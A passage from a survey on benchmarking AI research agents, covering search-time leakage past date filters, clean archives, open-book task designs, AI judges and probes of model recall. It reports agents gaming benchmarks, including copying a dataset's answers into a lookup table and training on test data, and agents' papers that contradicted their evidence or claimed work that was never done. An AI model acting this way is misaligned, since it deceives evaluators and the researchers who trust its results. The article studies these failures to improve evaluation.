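| Questions with at least one page rated 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The last two rows count questions, not searches, and each question had around 100 pages, so a system that read only five of them would run into a leak less often. The model's ratings are also imperfect. They matched human labels on 76.1% of 134 pages, although most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

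El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks helped, using the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over the questions. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

On 93 yes-or-no questions, the forecasting model scored 0.244 without any pages and 0.242 with pages that contained nothing from after the cutoff. With only the pages rated 3 or 4, about five per question, its score improved to 0.108. Almost all of the apparent improvement from search on these questions would therefore have come from leaks.

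That is close to a worst case. The researchers chose the 93 questions because each had at least one page that gave the answer, and the model received only the leaky pages, so it didn't have to find them among a hundred others. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times. The result shows how far leaks can move a score, but not how much they have inflated any published score.

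### How later information gets past the date

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways that later information gets past a date filter. The simplest is through a page that its owner keeps updating. For a November 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filtered search returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Many machine learning pages are also updated over time, including leaderboards, GitHub project pages and lists of recommended methods.

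The page around an article can also change after the article is published. For the same question, the search returned a 2016 article whose "related articles" box mentioned a December 2023 launch. A sidebar link on a blog post about training small models could likewise reveal the fast script.

The third route for later information is a wrong date on the page. One page listed 2020 as its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. Filtering the results again by the dates that pages give would not remove it.

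The fourth is harder to notice because nothing on the page states the answer. One question, from October 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a timeline of conflict between the two countries that ran from 1951 to 2025 and included no war, so a reader could infer the answer. A recent, thorough list of ways to speed up training would similarly reveal to a research agent which ideas hadn't worked, because it would leave them out.

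Leaks were also more common for older questions. On Google, about 46% of pages had later information for questions from 2021 or 2022, compared with 26.6% for questions from 2025, presumably because the pages' owners had had more time to change them. A benchmark that relies on a search engine's date filter may therefore get easier every year even if its tasks stay the same. ResearchGym's date limit would have this problem if it relied on the search engine's dates, although its agents searched so rarely that leaks probably made little difference to their scores.

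### Ranking can leak too

Even if a date-limited search excludes every page updated after the cutoff, the order of the results can still reflect later events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "jan 6" and asked for results from before 2020. One of the top results was an article about how the Electoral College works, although the date became strongly connected with American elections only after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect that later events affected the ranking, but they can't look inside the search engine to confirm it.

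The effect could matter a great deal in machine learning. In May, the optimiser paper might have been one of fifty proposals for faster training, most of which turned out to be useless on language models. By December, hundreds of projects use it, and a search engine that counts links will rank it first. An agent that tries the top result is then using information from after the cutoff to choose an idea, even though everything it read was written earlier.

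Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking results by word statistics or with an older embedding model, though they expect worse results. The drop in quality may be small for agents, since the one Hu and colleagues tested did better with keyword matching than with a more elaborate retriever.

They also point out that deleting leaky pages can inflate a forecaster's score. An article may have pointed towards the wrong outcome until its owner updated it. If the filter removes the article, the forecaster never sees misleading evidence that a real forecaster would have faced. The same would happen on a research task if the filter removed a page that had recommended a bad optimiser and was later corrected. Keeping the old version of the page avoids this.

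### Collections with reliable dates

Several groups have therefore stopped relying on search engines for dates. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) combines 11 benchmarks, with more than 2,400 problems in total, and search tools that can exclude papers from after a chosen date. The cutoff is 1 June 2025 for a paper-finding task and 17 October 2024 for a set of biology questions. These dates reflect when each benchmark was new, not when an answer became public. They are meant to give every agent the same papers, so that none can win by having a better database, and to stop new papers from changing the results.

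AstaBench provides the paper collection only for the literature tasks. For coding, data analysis and whole research projects, the standard tool is a programming notebook. The suite therefore measures reading and experimenting separately, and its scores can't show whether an agent that reads well also gets better experimental results.

In each of BioStudyBench's 25 tasks, an agent has to answer a question from a biomedical study published between July and September 2026. The agent has to find the public data, analyse it and report a result, which the evaluators compare with the study's finding. Li and colleagues kept the literature available because agents need it to understand what the variables mean and what conventions earlier studies followed. But they blocked the addresses and identifiers of the study itself, switched off web search and let the agent's command line reach only an approved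 list of sites.

Over 17,429 tool calls, the search tools returned 8,071 records, and none had a date after the cutoff. This is a good result for the date checks, but it is weaker evidence of what the records contained. Li and colleagues accept that an approved source could still hold part of an answer. After each run, they look up every paper the agent came across or cited from memory and flag any that came out too late.

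The approved sites include software package repositories. Access to these is fairly harmless in a medical study, but in the training-speed task a package released after the cutoff could contain the record holder's optimiser. A machine learning version would also have to limit packages by date.

Forecasting researchers have built the largest collections. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources. The articles come from Common Crawl, a public archive of saved web pages, so later edits to a page don't affect them. The simulation starts on 24 December 2025 and runs for about three months, and each day's articles appear when the agent reaches that day. Because the agents can use a command line, Goel and colleagues also blocked access to the internet and to folders of articles from later dates. They chose a local collection after finding date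 errors in outside search services.

New papers also come out during a research project, which a single cutoff doesn't capture. The NanoGPT Speedrun would suit a design like FutureSim's because every record has a date. An agent could start from the 45-minute script, read papers in the order they appeared and try to reach each record before the date contestants set it. No published benchmark appears to do this.

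### An archive combined with screened web pages

A frozen collection contains only what somebody saved, so Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, try to fill the gaps by adding live search. Their 287 questions all start from 1 July 2026. Half of each set of search results comes from an archive of 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, all saved as they were before that date. The archive ranks pages using only its own text, so later events can't affect the order.

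The other half comes from Google with a date limit, which Wang and colleagues use only as a first filter. Their program downloads each page, removes menus and advertisements, and passes the text to a language model, which checks whether it could have been public before the cutoff. The model flagged 16.0% of 302,561 pages as containing later information. The agent never sees pages that contain later information or whose timing is unclear. It doesn't see Google's titles and summaries either, because Google generates them at the time of the search.

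The reviewer is given neither the question nor the answer. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system, Agentic Time Machine, whose filter had access to the answer. That filter withheld an award forecast published two days before the announcement because the forecast matched the outcome. A filter for the training-speed task could make the same mistake. If it were given the fact that the record used the optimiser, it might hide the optimiser paper, which is the related work that clean search should keep.

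To check the reviewer's consistency, Wang and colleagues had it judge 3,087 pages twice, once with less reasoning and once with more. The two decisions matched on 95.7% of the pages. The review with less reasoning, which is the one they used, passed 14 pages (0.5%) that the other review judged to contain later information. The same model did both reviews, so the test can't detect leaks that the model misses every time.

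Eight models answered the questions without tools, with the archive alone, with screened web search alone and with both. Search helped all eight in every setting. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score works out at about 0.209 without tools, 0.180 with the archive and 0.173 with both. El Lahib and colleagues saw a much larger improvement, to 0.108, with leaky pages. Their questions and models were different, but a very large gain from search over past events should make an evaluator suspect leakage.

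The archive alone, which can't contain anything later than the cutoff date, produced nearly four fifths of the average gain. All eight models did slightly better with screened web search alone than with the archive alone, which could reflect leaks or better coverage. No model's score with both sources differed reliably from its score with either one. But in technology, health and culture, adding web pages roughly doubled the gain, probably because the useful evidence was on the websites of companies and regulators rather than in the news. Machine learning is probably more like these subjects than like economic news, because much of its knowledge is in code, documentation and blog posts.

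Models that read more pages also gained more from access (rank correlation 0.83). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without tools, but it read less than one page per question and gained less from search than the other four leading models. ResearchGym's agents also made little use of the access they had.

### Three kinds of access on the same proofs

The most direct comparison of clean search with the alternatives uses PACE's 51 tasks, in which an agent must prove mathematical results from 24 published papers, most of them about optimisation (finding the best value of a function). GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the proofs, and GPT-6 Astra graded them against hidden checklists, with no information about which system had written them. The comparison varied the agent's access to search and kept the agent, tasks and grading the same.

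| Access | Proof score (out of 100) | Checklist items fully proved, by weight | Complete proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web | 70.28 | 54.55% | 18 of 51 (35.29%) |
| Clean search, abstracts only | 75.16 | 60.75% | 20 of 51 (39.22%) |
| Live web | 80.82 | 68.90% | 29 of 51 (56.86%) |

There were two more complete proofs with clean search. Each task had one attempt per condition, so the increase could easily be luck, although the other two measures also rose. The abstracts probably helped a little.

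The live web added nine more, and this gap has at least two causes. The agent could find the published solutions, as PACE warns, and copying one would produce a complete proof. The agent also had much less to read with clean search, which returned only arXiv abstracts, while the live web has full papers, textbooks and lecture notes, many older than the cutoff. To use a theorem in a proof, the agent needs its exact conditions, which abstracts rarely give. Some of the nine proofs may therefore have come from reading that clean search ought to allow, and others from papers newer than the cutoff that help with a problem without solving it.

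If the agent copied all nine proofs, clean search deprived it of nothing it should have had. If it copied none, restricting it to abstracts lost it nine proofs, nearly half as many as it produced with abstracts. A fourth condition would help, in which the agent could read the full text of every paper that the date rule admits. Any gain over abstracts would come from fuller coverage, and the remaining gap would come from later or unarchived material, including the solutions. PACE's protocol already labels each retrieved text as a definition, a usable result, a method that still needs work or the requested answer. Applying those labels to the live-web runs would show how many proofs relied on a solution the agent had found.

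### What clean search costs

Abstracts would probably help even less in machine learning experiments. The agent might learn from the optimiser paper's abstract that the method trains image classifiers in a third fewer steps, but not how it changes the weights or which settings to use. The hint tests suggest that agents benefit most from this missing detail, especially as code, so an agent that gets nothing from abstracts may still be good at using full papers.

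Full papers are fairly easy to add, because arXiv keeps every version and its date. Code is harder to add, because although a repository usually records its past states, the dates come from the programmer's own computer and can be wrong. The designer would have to save a copy in advance or find one that somebody else saved. Blog posts, forum threads and documentation change without notice, and public archives hold only some of their earlier versions. A collection limited to papers with reliable dates therefore leaves out much of the informal knowledge that researchers use, such as which settings work and which published claims don't hold up.

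Clean search also doesn't change what the model remembers. All the results in PACE's 51 tasks are published, and the comparison can't show how many of the 18 proofs completed without the web came partly from memory. FutureSim, BioStudyBench, and Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by using events or studies from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, but those dates are approximate. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023, described a mid-November 2023 meeting between the American and Chinese presidents when told that its cutoff was November. The model may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

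Knowing a field well is an advantage even on tasks from after the cutoff. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers that came out after its cutoff, without any data or tools. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings. Yet among the papers that found an effect, it correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance 83% of the time. This prior knowledge is legitimate, but it makes a correct answer weak evidence that the agent got it from the literature or the data.

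Li and colleagues ran each of their 25 tasks with and without data and tools. The eight models passed 24% to 51% of the tasks without them and 56% to 95% with them, an average gain of 47 percentage points. The two conditions differ in access to data as well as literature, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from reading. Separating the effects of data and literature would require a third run with the data but no literature search.

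Tasks built on recent papers eventually expire, and BioStudyBench's will do so once models have knowledge cutoffs later than September 2026. Li and colleagues can then repeat the selection process on newer papers.

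## New tasks that allow open books

An open-book task lets the agent consult literature, code or documents while it works. Clean search hides recent material because it contains the answer, but if nobody has published an answer, nothing needs to be hidden and the agent can read whatever a researcher could. Designers can prevent the agent from looking up what it is scored on by asking a question that nobody has answered, by providing the best known answer and scoring only what the agent adds, or by supplying documents that exist nowhere else.

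### Unpublished questions with full web access

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two "shadow evaluations," in which people who wrote an unpublished paper grade an agent's attempt at the paper's central question as they would a conference submission. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect, without access to the correct answers, that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

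Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question using a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. The model had a Linux machine, $3,000 for model use, separate credit for GPUs and unrestricted web access. The researchers extended its deadline from five days to six. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1.

The reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and said that the agents' early hypotheses resembled the ones the reviewers had started with. The finished papers made less use of that reading. The personality paper cited 16 works and the original 52, while the detector paper cited 36 and the original 69. Fewer citations are to be expected, because the agent took on only one question from each original paper. But the reviewer of the detector paper also found no new positive contribution in it and named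 earlier papers that had covered the same material.

The agents' biggest problems were in how they ran the projects. In the personality run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the detector run, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, after small experiments on each, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Its own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agent added caveats instead of starting again. When the researchers repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, that agent failed in much the same ways.

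For agents at this level of ability, a shadow evaluation seems to reward judgement about evidence more than knowledge of the literature. An agent that made better use of the literature might still have done better. Nobody ran the agents without web access, so the study can't show how much reading helped. The researchers had also done some of the reading in advance, since their description of the detector problem listed several existing methods and explained why they didn't suit this kind of model.

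The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, both of which could have lowered the grades. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. These biases probably didn't change the verdicts, because the flaws the reviewers described are basic. Such biases would matter much more for a paper near the borderline.

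### Follow-up studies that scientists proposed

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced the reviewer's overall verdict with conditions set in advance. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, contributed 15 of their own papers. For each paper, a scientist proposed a follow-up study that they believed nobody had published. Most of the problems are in physics, chemistry, materials science and quantum computing, so the evidence comes mainly from computational science. A few involve machine learning. In one, the agent must extend a neural network that solves differential equations so that it also handles new starting conditions and boundaries.

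The agent gets the original paper with its code and data, a description of the follow-up, and the conditions for success. It can use the internet freely and has no time limit. In trial runs, agents often stopped early, so Lee and colleagues restart an agent up to five times after it finishes and ask it to check its work. The agent submits a paper, the code behind it and the logs.

One set of conditions covers what the follow-up must establish and deliver, and the other covers integrity, for example whether every number in the paper matches a log. Claude Opus 5 drafted both sets, and the scientists made 112 edits. GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission four times, and a condition counted as met if it passed in at least three of the four judgements.

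None of the nine agents' 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra was the most reliable agent, passing the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers.

The zero partly reflects strict grading. GPT-6 Astra met 83.6% of the conditions on content and deliverables, averaged over its papers. If an agent had an 84% chance of meeting each of 20 independent conditions, it would meet all 20 only about 3% of the time. Some conditions have little to do with the quality of the science. Required files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the experiments, were inadequate in 128 submissions. Only 83 submissions missed the scientific targets, and the other 52 have no recorded failure on those targets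 but failed other conditions.

This benchmark's nearest measure of knowledge use is a group of requirements on literature and originality. Open-weight models failed these on 34 of 45 submissions and proprietary models on 29 of 90. The difference is large, but the requirements cover both citing the right work and doing something new. All the agents also had internet access, so the difference may reflect general ability as much as use of the literature.

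Allowing search also depends on the scientists being right that nobody has published the follow-up. Eight of the original papers date from 2024 or earlier, and one has 428 citations. Another group could have tried something similar without the scientist hearing of it.

### Requests from inside a real project

The tasks in ARE-bench are much smaller. Each is a single request from a researcher's session with an agent, such as repairing a failed training run or restructuring a paper. Lin and colleagues restored the project's files as they stood when the researcher made the request, including failed attempts and outdated drafts, and summarised the earlier decisions that still applied. Nobody is likely to have published an answer, because each request concerns one person's unfinished files.

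The agent has network access if the researcher had it in the original session. A GLM-5.3 model judges the result against a hidden checklist of about 16 items. The checklist accepts any valid solution, not only the one from the original session. GPT-6.1 Sol passed every item on 66.2% of the 75 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 56.9%. The other five models scored below 40%.

Parts of the answer may exist elsewhere even if the request is unique to the project. The training run that matches photographs to a three-dimensional scene reproduces a published method. When the researcher checked, the method's official code repository contained only a description file. If its owners upload the code, an agent with network access could copy most of the repair.

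ARE-bench also allows a rough comparison between literature work and the rest of research. Averaged over the seven models, agents passed all the items on surveying literature and defining the problem in 77.7% of the tasks that had any, compared with 59.5% for experimental design and 57.4% for running and diagnosing experiments. Each figure comes from a different set of tasks, and many of the survey items involve fairly contained work, such as checking references or extracting key points, which is probably easier than finding the one paper that changes a project.

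| Study | What the agent gets | Who judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* | A research question, the open web, six days and $3,000 of model use | Authors of the unpublished paper, who know an AI wrote the submission | Both papers rejected |
| Lee and colleagues | A paper with its code and data, a proposed follow-up, the open web and no time limit | GPT-6 Astra, using conditions that scientists edited | None of 135 submissions met every condition |
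| Lin and colleagues | A project's files, a summary of earlier decisions, and the web if the researcher had it | GLM-5.3, using a hidden checklist | Best model met every item on 66.2% of tasks |

### Grading without an answer key

When nobody knows the answer, the verdict on a submission depends heavily on what the judge looks for. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its *Into the Unknown* submissions. In the shadow evaluations, the researchers read the same model's logs and code and found no evidence that it had hidden or misrepresented results. They were looking for deception, while the integrity check also fails a paper for an honest mismatch with its code. The scaffolds and tasks also differed, so the model may have behaved differently.

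Expert graders took days to review the two shadow papers in depth, which is one reason there were only two. Automated judging is much faster, and Lee and colleagues report about 63 hours for all 135 submissions, or 28 minutes each. But their judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the highest-scoring agent, and it may be more lenient with work that resembles its own.

ARE-bench provides some evidence on how much the choice of judge matters. Lin and colleagues compared verdicts from a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model on 9,874 checklist items. The models agreed on 92.8%, and in 648 of the 715 disagreements DeepSeek failed an item that Qwen passed. On a subset of 20 tasks, the two judges ranked agents in nearly the same order. An AI judge may therefore be good enough to compare agents even if it is too strict or too lenient to measure their success rates accurately. Agreement between two AI judges doesn't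 show that either is right, and Lin and colleagues name independent human labels as the next step.

Judges also need testing on good work. In the shadow evaluations, the agent's AI reviewer rejected the same papers that the experts did, but the researchers point out that it may reject everything. No submission passed in *Into the Unknown*, so its results also don't show whether the judge would accept a complete piece of research. Having a scientist carry out one of the follow-ups, and grading the result blind alongside the agents' papers, would show whether a good study can pass. Lin and colleagues tested their judge on bad work by giving it an empty submission and a fabricated one that looked complete. They required the empty one to score near zero and the fabricated one to score clearly below real attempts.

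### When the answer comes out

An open-book task goes out of date as soon as somebody publishes the answer. An agent working offline can't use a new paper until a later model has trained on it, but an agent with web access can find it the same day. One of the two shadow questions is already out of date. The personality paper became public after the experiments ended, so rerunning that question with a newer agent and web access would risk search-time contamination.

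The evaluators' own releases can speed this up. Lee and colleagues have published their benchmark, the agents' logs and the papers the agents wrote. None of those papers meets the conditions, so they don't contain a finished answer, but a later agent can learn from them which approaches failed. The scientists also chose follow-ups they would consider worth publishing, and any of these scientists could carry one out.

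The remedy in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* is to find new unpublished papers with willing authors. Conferences produce plenty of these every year, so supply is less of a problem than reviewing time. Scores from different years are then hard to compare because both the tasks and the reviewers change. A question whose paper has since been published is still useful with clean search, because the publication date is known and the designer can limit the agent to earlier material.

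### Starting from the best known solution

Publishing a task's solution does less damage if the designer gives that solution to every agent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that their agent did better on Kaggle competitions when it ran for longer, but they couldn't tell whether it was reasoning better or had more chances to recall a winning solution. They discuss two remedies. One is to test agents on closed or private benchmarks. The other is to let agents use everything public, including winning solutions and technical blog posts, as a knowledge base, then have them look for what is still missing and try to improve on the best result so far.

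They don't propose a scoring rule, but the training-speed task suggests a simple one. The agent gets the 15-minute script, every write-up of it, and the open web. The score is the share of the remaining time that it removes:

gain = (t_known − t_agent) / t_known

Here t_known is the training time of the supplied script and t_agent is the training time of the agent's version. An agent that returns the script unchanged scores 0, although it would have scored a perfect 1 on the scale used for the speedrun tasks. An agent that cuts the time from 15 to 13.5 minutes scores 1.5/15 = 0.10. Remembering the script gives no advantage because every agent is given it, so a blocklist is unnecessary.

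This design rewards knowledge that the record holder lacked or didn't use. If the 15-minute script already contains the new optimiser, the optimiser paper is of little use. If it doesn't, the paper could be the quickest way to improve the script, provided that the agent recognises the paper's relevance and can make the optimiser work with the script's other changes. The agent also has to understand why the script is fast, since a new technique may cancel the benefit of an old one.

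The gains are often small, which makes them hard to measure. The Aster system's speedrun record improved on the previous one by only about 1.7%. If the supplied script takes between 14.7 and 15.3 minutes on different runs, a single result of 14.8 doesn't show that the new script is faster, so the evaluators have to time both scripts repeatedly. Many agents would also score zero, so the test couldn't rank the weaker ones. ResearchGym's agents rarely beat even the baselines in their repositories, and the best known solution is usually harder to beat.

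A fixed, hidden evaluation helps separate real gains from lucky ones. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system, the agent never sees the labels that determine its score, and the system chooses the final solution on a further set of labels not used in the search. When the researchers let the agent evaluate itself, its average rank among human competitors after 72 hours fell from the 76th percentile to the 56th. Lucky data splits and bugs in the agent's evaluation code had made some poor solutions look good.

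### Improvements that aren't real

Hidden labels don't help if the agent can download them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran their agent on the 20 tasks of AIRS-Bench, where it beat the recorded best result on 11. They read the code behind every solution and found that only six of the 11 were clean.

On a task that involved answering questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the dataset's public repository and put the correct answers in a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, while the best recorded score was 0.78. On a task about what pronouns refer to, it trained on examples from the test set, which was public under another name. On a programming task, it used a code model whose training data probably included the benchmark.

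The remaining two concern SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs. The agent chose models that others had already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is very close to what SICK tests. Hambardzumyan and colleagues treat this as the mildest of the problems, and it's debatable whether it is a problem at all, because picking a well-suited public model is general know-how. It is unfair only if the comparison is meant to show a better method and the recorded result came from a less suitable model.

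Most of the clean gains came on tasks where the agent trained its models from scratch, including four on predicting properties of molecules. On one of these it cut the error by 29%, mainly by combining several copies of a known type of network with a simple physics-based estimate. The researchers describe the techniques as typical of competitive Kaggle work rather than as fundamental advances. That is encouraging for a test of knowledge use, because agents beat a published result by applying existing techniques.

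However, the best result recorded for a task isn't always the best one known, and an agent can beat an old result just by using a newer model, as one did on AIRS-Bench. The designer therefore has to find the current best solution before each round of testing and give it to the agent.

This upkeep is the main difference from a private benchmark. A private task measures all the progress from a problem to a solution, and its scores stay comparable as long as the task stays secret. A task that starts from the best known solution measures only further improvement, but it needs no secrecy, and each newly published record becomes the next starting point. Scores from different years then aren't directly comparable, since cutting 10% from a 13.5-minute script is probably harder than cutting 10% from a 15-minute one. A company with an unpublished training script could combine the two approaches by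 asking agents to improve its own best version.

### Documents that exist nowhere else

Designers can also give the agent new knowledge, in documents that it can't have seen in training or found online, and set a task that depends on those documents. For example, Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and very little text on the web, so a model that translates it after reading a grammar book must have learned most of what it knows of the language from the book. A private code library could serve the same purpose for programming, since an agent that has never seen the library's functions has to read the manual to use them.

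Grading is easy because the designer knows the right answer. A translation can be compared with a speaker's and a program can be run against its tests, so neither needs a panel of experts or an AI judge.

An agent with web access would find the 15-minute script for the current training-speed task. To allow open books, the task needs a different text to learn from. Suppose this is a private archive of machine logs, and a private manual explains that a third of every record is a checksum, a code calculated from the other fields to catch copying errors. A language model can't usefully learn to predict these codes, and the target loss ignores them. An agent that reads the manual can remove them and train on a third less text.

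The starting script again takes 40 minutes, and the designer's own solution takes 14. Without the manual, an agent borrows ideas from the public 15-minute script and gets the time down to 24 minutes. With the manual, it also removes the checksums and gets down to 16 minutes. On the scale used for the speedrun tasks, these runs score (40 − 24)/(40 − 14) = 0.62 and (40 − 16)/(40 − 14) = 0.92. Both runs had access to the open web, so general know-how and related work helped in both, and the difference of about 0.30 measures what the agent gained from the manual.

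The run without the manual is essential, because a good agent might notice the checksums by looking at the data. If it does, the manual adds nothing, and the score measures careful experimentation rather than reading. A designer who wants to test reading therefore has to choose facts that take longer to discover than to look up.

### Whether agents use what they are given

Even when the right document is in the folder, agents often fail to apply it. ARE-bench includes checks that depend on earlier decisions in a project, or on its papers, code and other files. When Lin and colleagues scored work only on the stated deliverables and general professional standards, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 each passed about 69% of tasks. Adding the contextual checks lowered the pass rates for the same work to 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%, respectively.

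Adding checks can only lower a strict score, so some drop was certain, but its size is still informative. The three models were almost level under the narrower scoring and more than 11 points apart under the full checks. When repairing the photograph-matching run, for example, the weaker attempt replaced the distance measure in the paper's formula with its square but didn't adjust the settings that depended on it. Lin and colleagues' figures combine earlier decisions with supplied files, so they don't show how many failures came from misreading documents alone.

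This kind of failure is a reason to supply documents, since a benchmark that never requires close reading can't detect it. But invented documents can make reading too easy. A manual that states the useful fact plainly tests little more than following instructions, whereas real papers omit settings, overstate results and contradict one another. The designer of the log task could add a notebook of past experiments that includes failed runs and one claim that is wrong. The agent would then have to decide what to believe, which is closer to how researchers use the literature.

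Supplied documents can leak like any other private material, and an agent with open web access could post them online. But they are easier to replace than an open research problem. The designer can move the checksum, change the record format, regenerate the logs and update the manual, so a model that memorized the format from an earlier version would no longer have the right one.

### Putting the search back

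All these designs make finding knowledge easier than it is in real research. *Into the Unknown* supplies the paper to build on, ARE-bench restores the files a researcher had already collected, and an agent that starts from the best known solution is given the most relevant document. An agent given a manual doesn't have to search at all. The shadow evaluations leave the most searching to the agent, but the task description still named some of the relevant methods.

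The INSPIRE and ResearchGym results showed that agents search poorly. A high score with a supplied manual would therefore overstate how well the same agent uses knowledge when it has to notice that it needs it.

The designer of the log task could hide the manual among several hundred other internal documents and give the agent a search tool. Suppose the agent takes 24 minutes without the manual, 21 when it has to search for it, and 16 when the designer supplies it. Supplying the manual then saves eight minutes, while searching for it saves only three, because the agent fails to find it or finds it too late. The designer would need several runs in each condition to trust differences of that size.

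## Telling recall from reading in the scores

Controlling what an agent can look up doesn't change what its model learned in training. Suppose the agent in the training-speed task has clean search and cuts the script's running time from 40 minutes to 20. It may have earned that same score either by reading the optimiser paper and making the method work, or by remembering the 15-minute script and rebuilding most of it without opening a paper.

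*IdeaScientist* (2026), which tests systems that propose research ideas, stops its search tool from returning papers published since 1 January 2026, but acknowledges that the models may still have known some of them. Evaluators who want to credit a score to reading therefore have to separately measure what a model already knows.

### Asking the model what it knows

A closed-book probe asks a model, without any tools, what it remembers about a task. Wan and Zhu (2026) used one in *TwinLab-Bench* on 52 laboratory-science tasks built from the records of real laboratories. The agent receives the notebooks and data that a laboratory had at one point in its work and designs experiments. A simulation based on the laboratory's records returns the results. A judge model then compares the agent's report with what the laboratory later found. The records are public, so a model could have read the findings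 in training.

Wan and Zhu questioned each model about every task in two separate calls, asking in one where the task came from and what the model remembered of the source, and in the other for the most likely answer. Claude Opus 5.5 named the source of nine tasks but recalled none of the conclusions, and for two tasks it worked out the answer without data. Claude Fable 5.2 named 16 sources, two of which it could have identified from the task description, and recalled one conclusion. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen named between one and four sources and recalled no conclusions.

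The models didn't score higher on tasks whose source they recognised either. Opus 5.5 averaged 43.3 out of 100 on the nine tasks whose source it named and 43.2 on the 22 it didn't recognise. Fable 5.2 averaged 49.0 on the tasks it recognised and 58.7 on those it didn't, though these groups are small enough for that gap to be chance.

Evaluators have to ask a model directly what it remembers, because recall may not be visible in an agent's work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what individual parts of small language models do. They compared its explanations with published human analyses of six cases. One well-known analysis covers how GPT-2 completes a sentence about one person giving something to another. When asked about this case without running any experiments, Claude listed the relevant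 parts by number and the functions the original researchers had assigned to them.

The agent's ordinary work had given little sign of this. It never mentioned recognising the case, mostly used its own wording, and still made mistakes in its explanations. Someone reading the logs would have seen it form hypotheses and run experiments, and could reasonably have credited the result to that work.

Claude didn't appear to remember some of the other cases, but it could guess at the answers. Without experiments, its explanation of how a model keeps track of which object is in which box was close to the published one. Haklay and colleagues point out that researchers have documented only a few behaviours of this kind, so there are few plausible answers. Informed guessing is a legitimate use of prior knowledge, but it lets an agent match a published finding without doing the analysis that the test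 is supposed to measure. Unlike a question about the source, Wan and Zhu's request for the most likely answer can detect such guessing.

On the training-speed task, an evaluator could ask the model how the record holder reached 15 minutes, then ask for the best changes to the 40-minute script. If the model names the right optimiser and settings in either reply, the agent didn't need to read anything to find them. The same probe would show whether the hint in a hint test contains anything the model can't already recall.

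### Scoring recall from titles

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) turned the closed-book probe into a numerical score. The paper measures how much guidance a model needs to arrive at the central idea of a new deep learning paper, and this measurement makes sense only if the model hasn't read that paper. To check, Wen, Ma and Liang gave Claude Opus 5 the titles of 849 papers from May 2023 to August 2026, all of which had topped a daily list on Hugging Face, and asked for each paper's problem, method and findings. If a title had a colon, they kept only the words before it, because subtitles often describe the method. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored each reply from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a private summary of the paper.

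Recall was high for papers up to November 2025, when the monthly mean was 87.9, but the mean fell to 52.6 for December papers. Evaluators can use this drop to locate the end of a model's knowledge without relying on the developer's stated date. The December mean is still well above the level for much newer papers, so the model probably knew only some of that month's papers. The monthly means are rough because each month had only 15 to 25 papers.

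Wen and colleagues then excluded every paper on which any of the five models they audited scored 80 or more. This left 40 papers for development and 87, all from May to September 2026, for the main test. The models' average scores on those 87 ranged from 1.5 for GPT-6 Astra to 27.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these papers are probably too new for the models to have trained on them, so a score in the twenties suggests how much a model can guess from a title. Astra may have averaged near zero because it declined to guess, so a low score doesn't prove that a model remembers nothing.

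A cutoff of 80 removes papers that a model knows well but can leave in papers it partly remembers. A reply that scores 70 might still contain the paper's central idea. The audit covered Claude Fable 5, but the main test used its successor, Fable 5.1, which may know more.

Small audits are much less informative. *IdeaScientist* gave five models the titles of ten recent papers and found no reliable recall. But a model that remembered one recent paper in ten would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of remembering none of ten chosen at random. An audit of ten titles can rule out widespread memorisation but can't show that a particular task is uncontaminated.

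### Changing the facts behind the task

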